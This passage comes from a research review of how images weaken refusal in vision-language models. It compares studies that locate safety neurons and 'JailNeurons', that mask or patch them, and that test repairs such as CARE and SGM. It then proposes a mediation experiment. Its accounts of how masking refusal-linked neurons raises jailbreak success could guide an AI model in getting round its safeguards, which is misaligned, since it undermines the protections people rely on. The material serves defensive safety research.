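Masking safety neurons raised attack success above the random control by 25 points for image-dominant requests and 38 points for text-dominant ones. So the model depends on these neurons in both cases, but more when the harm is in the text. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for text safety neurons.

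The absolute attack success rates depend on the judge. Shi and colleagues count every reply that their judge, Qwen-Guard, doesn't label safe as a successful attack. Human annotators agreed with about 93% of its labels on a sample of 1,280 replies. But when a second judge, Llama-Guard, rescored a competing defence, the attack success rate on image-dominant requests fell from 12.2% to 2.5%. The masking results use only Qwen-Guard.

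Within each language, the safety neurons for image-dominant and text-dominant requests overlapped by about 70% to 80%, whereas two random selections of 3% of the neurons would overlap by about 3%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model maps both kinds of harm into a shared space of meanings. However, their search also used a written prompt telling the model that the input was harmful and that it had to refuse, and this prompt alone could produce much of the overlap.

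The comparison between languages gives some reason to suspect that many of the selected neurons respond to wording. The lists for French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55% to 60%, and the Chinese list overlapped with those for Indo-European languages by only 30% to 40%. Changing the language altered the list more than moving the harm from text to image did. This would also make sense if some safety neurons are specific to a language.

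Shi and colleagues also report that languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success, with a correlation of −0.81 for image-dominant requests and −0.70 for text-dominant ones. But the number of safety neurons doesn't measure how active they are. The search removes neurons that also rank at the top on benign inputs, so a high count means that harmful and benign inputs in that language most strongly activate different neurons. The correlation may therefore show only that the model refuses more reliably in languages where it processes the two kinds of input differently. It is also based on ten languages, some closely related. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the text-dominant correlation would run from about −0.92 to −0.13.

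Shi and colleagues also applied the neurons they had found for one type of harm to the other type. Attack success fell by an average of 45% when they applied text-dominant neurons to image-dominant requests, and by 60% in the reverse direction. They interpret this as evidence that the two types of harm share some safety neurons, but they give no figures for random neurons in this test. In their main experiments, fine-tuning random neurons reduced attack success on image-dominant requests by 75%, so a reduction of 45% or 60% doesn't by itself show that the selected neurons work better than random ones.

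### Neurons that work against refusal

An image could also cause a failure by adding activity that opposes refusal, even if the safety neurons remain fully active. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, looked for such activity in four VLMs. In successful attacks, they searched for the parts of each layer whose removal would make the model begin its reply with "Sorry". They call these parts JailNeurons.

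For each layer, they train a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every coordinate of the layer's output h:

new h = (1 − m) × h

The training chooses m to minimise

λ × (sum of the values in m) + (penalty for a low probability of "Sorry")

The first term keeps the mask small, and λ controls how strongly. Coordinates whose mask value exceeds a cut-off count as JailNeurons. At the setting used for the main results, they made up less than 2% of all coordinates.

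Gan and colleagues then took 500 successful attacks and removed the JailNeurons from one layer at a time. The probability of "Sorry" rose from at most 0.1% to about 20% in Janus-Pro-7B and to between 25% and 46% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing five times as many randomly chosen coordinates never raised the probability above 0.5%.

That comparison favours the JailNeurons because the training selected them, and not the random coordinates, for exactly this outcome. In Janus-Pro, the result was also nearly identical in all seven layers reported, at 20.2% to 20.8%. This could reflect the point at which training stops enlarging the mask to raise the probability, rather than each layer's importance to the attack. A fairer control would be a mask trained to produce some other unlikely first word.

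Tests across different attacks are more convincing. Gan and colleagues identified JailNeurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B using only a mixed collection of attacks, then removed them and tested the model on a separate set of optimised images. The probability that the reply began with "Sorry" rose to between 18% and 30%, so these JailNeurons affect more than the attacks used to find them. But the tests measure only the first word of the reply.

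Safety training reduced the number of JailNeurons. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, their share of the coordinates in each tested layer fell from 0.9%–1.8% to 0.5%–0.9% after fine-tuning against requests written as text in images. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task left the share about the same. Safety training may have removed activity that opposes refusal, or a model that is already closer to refusing may need a smaller mask to make it say "Sorry".

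Gan and colleagues describe JailNeurons as distinct from safety neurons but don't measure the overlap between them. The two sets could overlap, because a coordinate's contribution to refusal can be positive on one input and negative on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coordinate contributes +2 to refusal on a plain harmful request and −1 during an attack. Removing it would reduce refusal of the plain request and increase refusal during the attack. A search on refused requests would therefore identify it as a safety neuron, and a search on successful attacks would identify it as a JailNeuron. The change from +2 to −1 would be both a loss of activity that promotes refusal and a gain of activity that opposes it.

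These coordinates also differ from the neurons in the other studies. Many feed-forward neurons and attention heads contribute to each coordinate of a layer's output, so removing a coordinate removes part of each one's contribution. Gan and colleagues don't compare the same request with and without its image, so their results don't show whether the image caused the opposing activity.

Some visual neurons may work against refusal even without an attack. In Qwen3-VL-2B, switching off the few visual neurons that Li and colleagues found made the model refuse ordinary harmful pictures more often.

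### Why the searches find different neurons

Yu et al. and Shi et al. find many neurons that help models refuse requests that include images, but Li et al. find almost none when they search with images. The searches differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Text used with harmful images in the search | Rule for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Request, plus an instruction to refuse | Top 3% of a layer on harmful inputs but not on benign ones |
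| Shi and colleagues | Feed-forward neuron | Request, plus an instruction to refuse | The same |
| Li and colleagues | Single channel in the feed-forward block or attention output | Neutral instruction | Separates refused from answered inputs, and reduces refusal when patched alone |
| Gan and colleagues | Coordinate of a layer's output | Text of a successful attack | Removal makes "Sorry" more likely |

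The selection rules explain much of the difference in numbers. In a model with 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 3% is 330 neurons per layer and more than 10,000 in total, before the subtraction. This rule will return some neurons for almost any two sets of inputs, because it ranks neurons without requiring each one to pass a test. The stricter search can return none, as it did for Gemma-4-31B, and can miss many weak contributions that masking a large group would reveal.

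The choice of components matters less. The two groups that use the 3% rule leave out attention, even though Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads matter for refusal. But Li and colleagues included attention outputs and still found few visual neurons. Only 5 of the 40 they confirmed across all ten models were in attention.

The written text in the image searches is probably more important. The neutral instruction gives no hint of harm, so a neuron qualifies only if it responds to something in the picture. The added instructions in the other two studies state the harm in words. The neurons those studies describe as shared between modalities may therefore be mostly the ones Li and colleagues call text safety neurons. If so, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since those neurons also help most models refuse harmful pictures. None of the results requires a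 separate set of neurons for harm in pictures.

The studies also appear to differ in how well their findings carry over to new data. The visual neurons that Li and colleagues found had little consistent effect on new pictures, whereas Yu and colleagues found their image neurons with one benchmark and masked them successfully on another. The added warning text could also explain this success, because it was the same for every picture and so would favour neurons with a general role in refusal over neurons tied to the look of a particular set of pictures.

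Results on attention heads also point to a shared mechanism. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how evidence of a hazard reaches the final token, where the model forms a verdict. It ranks the attention heads that carry a late step of this process, once for text evidence and once for image evidence. The two top-20 lists share 14 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 16 in InternVL3-8B and 12 in Gemma-3-12B, while random lists would share about one to four. Two lists from different halves of the same text data share 17, 18 and 11 heads, so the overlap between text and images is close to the highest this method could find.

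Even if images and text share a route, it can carry less of the information from images. Blocking this step in all the relevant heads of Gemma-3-12B removed 82% of the difference between verdicts when the evidence was text, but only 27% when it was an image. In the other two models, blocking had slightly more effect for images than for text. These results are also for verdicts, not refusals, and a model can recognise a hazard without refusing.

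Two checks could settle some of the disagreement fairly easily. Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both studied Qwen3-VL-8B, so researchers could test how far the methods agree by checking whether the 92 text neurons and three visual neurons from the stricter search appear on the longer lists. Repeating the 3% search with the neutral instruction would show how much of the overlap between text and images comes from the added warning.

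To test for suppression, researchers would need to start with safety neurons confirmed on text alone and see which become less active when an image is added. Neurons shared between text and images are the least likely to show suppression, because a neuron that images strongly suppress would tend to rank low in a search that uses images and so drop out of the shared set.

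## Does repairing activations show what caused the failure?

Without a direct comparison of neuron activity, researchers usually argue for suppression by repairing activations. They strengthen refusal-related activations while an image is present, find that the model refuses more often, and infer that the image had made those activations too weak. This shows that the activations influence refusal, but not that the image changed them.

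Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the total push towards refusal exceeds 5, and that its safety neurons contribute 6 on a harmful text request. Adding an image could stop the refusal in at least three ways: by reducing the neurons' contribution to 4, by leaving it at 6 but causing other parts of the model to push against refusal by 2, or by raising the threshold to 7. Doubling the neurons' contribution would restore refusal in all three cases, even though the image weakened the neurons only in the first.

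### What an edit can show about location

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned early on about this kind of inference in text models. Editing a component may change a behaviour as expected, but that alone doesn't show that the component is the only or best place to edit.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the problem on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a text model. An existing method picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds the average difference between true-answer and false-answer activations to those heads. The edit worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

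But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training across all the heads. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective. The first comparison favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to determine the edit.

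The result comes from one model and one behaviour, but it fits what Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B, where fine-tuning random neurons made the model almost as safe as fine-tuning the selected ones. The more freedom researchers have in choosing an edit, the less they can learn from its success about the place they edited. They have much less freedom when they copy in a value that the model produced on another input.

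### Different diagnoses, similar success

A successful repair doesn't by itself show what caused the failure, because papers that target different possible causes all report large drops in attack success. Zou and colleagues' ShiftDC removes a shift that supposedly makes requests look safe, while CMRM moves the model's state back towards the one that text produces. JRS-Rem, by Wei and colleagues, removes a shift into a state where the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, and Yu and colleagues amplify safety neurons.

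In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) add a repair called CARE, which removes directions linked to harmful inputs. In the supplement, they compare it with two other repairs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Repair | What it assumes | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.3% | 20.0% |
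| ShiftDC | The image makes requests look safe | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| ProFS | Toxicity in a language model occupies a few removable directions | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| CARE | Harmful directions arise in both image and text tokens | 8.7% | 6.6% |

ProFS comes from work on text models and does not address images, yet it removed more than 60% of the successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' comparisons, SARSteer, a defence against audio attacks, reduced attack success on text-and-image requests in Qwen2.5-Omni from 51.2% to 22.2%. Immune, which adjusts word probabilities as the model generates text, reduced it to 30.8%.

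The size of the improvement doesn't show which diagnosis is right either, because it also depends on how strongly each method intervenes and how well its developers tuned it.

### Reducing harm without strengthening refusal

Wang, AprilPyone and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, make models safer without looking for safety neurons at all. They search for neurons linked to toxic content and turn them down. For each feed-forward neuron they compute a, the probability that a random toxic example activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. They then multiply the activation of each selected neuron by

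λ = 2 × (1 − a)

A neuron with a = 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activation, while one with a = 0.5, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of example, keeps all of it.

The abstract reports that harmful output fell from 48.2% to 2.5%. In the detailed results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 2.5% figure is for SGM combined with ECSO, the defence that replaces an image with a description when the model's first answer seems unsafe.

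| Image | No defence | SGM alone | SGM with ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 59.0% | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| Picture and drawn words | 50.9% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Drawn words | 34.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Average | 48.2% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Even alone, SGM removed about 84% of the harmful output. The test prompts asked for abusive descriptions of pictures, and with SGM the model usually described the picture in neutral or positive terms and rarely refused. By the logic of the repair argument, this would show that overactive toxic neurons caused the harm and that weak safety neurons did not contribute. That conclusion is no better supported than the conclusion that suppressed safety neurons caused the harm.

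The comparison has limits. A model that writes abuse on request may be failing differently from one that explains how to commit a crime. Wang, AprilPyone and Echizen tested only LLaVA and the closely related ShareGPT4V, and didn't measure needless refusals. The intervention is also broad. The harmful rate was lowest when they selected every neuron with *a* above 0.4, which is more than 72% of the neurons in the affected layers. At that setting the formula even strengthens some neurons, by up to 20%. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a general change in how the model writes. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, which tests general visual ability, fell from 25.1 to 23.4.

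### Splitting the image's effect in two

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the image's effect on refusal passes through a chosen set of neurons, called the mediator. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) applies the method to models that combine text and images. It divides the total effect of a change into an indirect part, which passes through the mediator, and a direct part, which bypasses it.

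For safety neurons, let R(input, m) be the refusal rate when the model receives an input and its safety neurons have the values m. The input is either a request as text alone or the same request with an image. The values m(text) and m(image) are those that the neurons take on these two inputs. Then

total effect = R(image, m(image)) − R(text, m(text))

direct effect = R(image, m(text)) − R(text, m(text))

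indirect effect = R(image, m(image)) − R(image, m(text))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. R(image, m(text)) describes a situation that never arises in normal use, so researchers have to create it by activation patching. They run the text-only request, record the safety neurons' activations, and copy those values into the model while it processes the request with the image. The image can still affect the rest of the model.

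In the invented example below, two models each receive 100 harmful requests. The image weakens the safety neurons in model A and leaves them unchanged in model B.

| Condition | Refusals, model A | Refusals, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90 | 90 |
| With image | 60 | 60 |
| With image, safety neurons at their text-only values | 80 | 60 |
| With image, safety neurons tripled | 95 | 95 |
| Text only, safety neurons at their with-image values | 75 | 90 |

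The total effect is −30 in both models. In model A, the direct effect is 80 − 90 = −10 and the indirect effect is 60 − 80 = −20, so the safety neurons account for two thirds of the lost refusals. In model B, the indirect effect is zero, because copying in the text-only values changes nothing. Tripling the neurons' activity would work equally well in both models, so a study that did only that couldn't tell them apart. Tripling restores the text-only values only if the image cut every neuron's activation to exactly a third.

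The last row of the table shows the reverse intervention, which sets the safety neurons to their with-image values while the model receives only text. In model A, this removes 15 refusals, not 20. The two estimates can differ because the image may also change how later layers respond to the safety neurons, so a study should report both.

One difficulty in a real model is that image tokens have no counterpart in the text-only run, so researchers can copy values only at tokens that both inputs share, mainly those at the end of the request and in the reply. For the reply, they could adapt Chen and colleagues' dynamic patching and feed each word into the text-only run as the model writes it.

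Second, an indirect effect doesn't show why the neurons became less active. If the image stopped the model from recognising harm, neurons that respond to recognised harm would also become less active, and copying in their text-only values would supply the missing signal. Mediation can therefore show that reduced safety-neuron activity caused a failure, but a separate measure of recognition is needed to tell whether the request looked benign to the model.

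*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* comes closest to a mediation estimate for refusal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal signal predicted 56% of the image's effect on harmless requests when the image came after the request, and 83% when it came before. But these predictions come from measuring the signal, not from holding it fixed. The study did intervene by adding and removing the activation shift caused by a blank image, but this changed the whole activation vector at one position rather than a set of safety neurons. The intervention also covered only harmless requests. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests both with and without the image, so there were almost no failures to explain.

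### How CARE locates unsafe behaviour

Fu and colleagues say CARE, presented at CVPR 2026, uses causal mediation to find the neurons and layers responsible for unsafe behaviour. They first blocked layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen and 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision.

Within those layers, they then disabled the feed-forward blocks or replaced the attention weights with uniform ones. Disabling the feed-forward blocks had the larger effect. When Qwen received requests about physical harm with generated pictures, attack success was 33% normally, 40% with uniform attention and 55% without the feed-forward blocks.

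These experiments don't separate the image's direct and indirect effects, because no run holds a component at its text-only value while the image stays in place. The results also locate layers and blocks rather than individual neurons. Blocking the layers made the models less safe, so the layers seem to contain part of the safeguard rather than the source of the unsafe behaviour.

Disabling the same feed-forward blocks also weakens Qwen's refusals when there is no image. When Fu and colleagues gave it the physical-harm requests as text alone, disabling the blocks raised attack success from 31% to 51%, almost as much as with images. Refusal therefore depends on these blocks for both kinds of input, so the effect of disabling them doesn't show that images interfere with them.

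The repair works on the feed-forward activations in the middle layers:

1. Select the eighth of the image tokens and the eighth of the text tokens that seem most relevant to successful attacks.
2. Find the 256 directions along which activations vary most on harmful inputs relative to benign ones, separately for images and text.
3. Remove those directions from the current activation and add back a benign component.
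4. Combine the image and text corrections, giving more weight to the larger one.

CARE reduced attack success on optimised images in Qwen from 50–75% to 2–14%. The choice of directions matters, because removing random directions had almost no effect on any of the attacks in the control test. On MM-SafetyBench, for example, attack success was 36.1% with random directions removed and 36.3% without a repair.

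The choice of layers matters much less. In Qwen, average attack success was 11.5% when Fu and colleagues repaired the middle layers, 12.1% for early layers and 13.8% for late ones. The rates differed more in LLaVA-OneVision, where they were 21.7%, 26.8% and 23.8% respectively. Fu and colleagues take the lower rates for the middle layers as confirmation that they had located the right ones. But this is weak support, as Wang and Veitch's results would suggest, because repairing other layers worked nearly as well.

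After the repair, refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 15.1% to 21.9%, so part of the safety gain may come from the model refusing more requests in general. Qwen's MM-Vet score also fell by about 6%. The size of the gain is uncertain for LLaVA-OneVision, because Fu and colleagues give its original attack success rate on JailBreakV as 45.7% in one table and 22.0% in another. The repair lowered that rate to 7.0%, a reduction of 85% from the first figure or 68% from the second.

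### An experiment that could decide

The parts of a better test already exist. Li and colleagues have a method for confirming neurons one by one, with eight image conditions, and the blank-image study has harmless requests that are sensitive to small shifts. A decisive experiment would combine them as follows.

1. **Matched requests.** Every request states its full meaning in the text. The model receives it alone, with filler text as long as an image, and with a blank image, a harmless photograph and a related harmful picture. Half of the requests are harmful, and half are harmless but sound risky. The set includes requests that the model refuses only some of the time.
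2. **Neurons chosen in advance.** Researchers confirm the safety neurons on other requests, using text alone, and measure their activity in every condition. They also measure whether the model recognises the harm, with a probe and a direct question.
3. **Restoration and its reverse.** They copy each request's text-only values into the run with the image, and the with-image values into the text-only run.
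4. **Controls.** They repeat both interventions on random neurons from the same layers, chosen so that copying changes them by as much as it changes the safety neurons.
5. **Several model families.** The sample includes models that an image makes looser, models that it makes stricter and models that it hardly affects.

Judges should record whether a reply contains harmful help and, if the model declined, why. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) sorts replies into attempted answers, refusals for safety, refusals for lack of visual evidence, and refusals with no clear reason. The reason matters when the image is blank, since a model might decline only because the picture shows nothing.

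The four views predict different results when the text is plainly harmful.

| View | Activity of safety neurons with an image | Effect of restoring text-only values | Refusal of harmless requests with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Falls, mostly on requests that the model now answers | Most lost refusals return | Changes less than refusal of harmful ones |
| Displaced state | May stay the same while later layers stop responding to it | Few refusals return unless the rest of the state is restored too | May become unreliable in either direction |
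| Refusal reads text | Stays the same, because the words are the same | None | Stays the same |
| Moving threshold | Rises in stricter models and falls in looser ones, or stays the same if the shift happens later | Refusal returns to its text-only level if the shift passes through these neurons | Moves in the same direction as refusal of harmful ones |

Some of these views can be true together. A general threshold shift could work by weakening the safety neurons, and only the results on harmless requests would show that the effect wasn't specific to harm. If the model enters the jailbreak state that Wei and colleagues propose, refusal activity should also be weaker, and restoration could reverse that, so the experiment needs a separate measure of recognition.

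The view that refusal is triggered by text needs a further test in which only the picture is harmful. If this view is right, the safety neurons should be about as inactive with a harmful picture as with a harmless one. Copying in activations from a written description of the picture wouldn't settle the question, because that could restore refusal whether the image had suppressed the neurons or never activated them.

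Restoration may fail because the list of neurons is incomplete. Researchers can check this by setting the listed neurons to their average activations on benign requests, then measuring refusal on text-only requests. If refusal hardly falls, the failed restoration is weak evidence about what caused the failure. In Li and colleagues' ten models, ablating the text safety neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets used to find the neurons, so a failed restoration would be stronger evidence in some models than in others.

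Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a reasonable model to start with, because a harmful picture reduced its refusals by a net total of about 65 in the same group's tests. If half of 65 lost refusals returned, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a large indirect effect from none.

A model near its refusal threshold may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. If researchers pick the requests that changed and rerun them, some refusals will return by chance. They should therefore use one run to identify the changed requests and another to compare restoration with the random-neuron control.

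LLaVA-1.5-7B would give a larger sample of failures, even with a blank image. But it is an old model, and a result from it alone wouldn't show how newer models fail.
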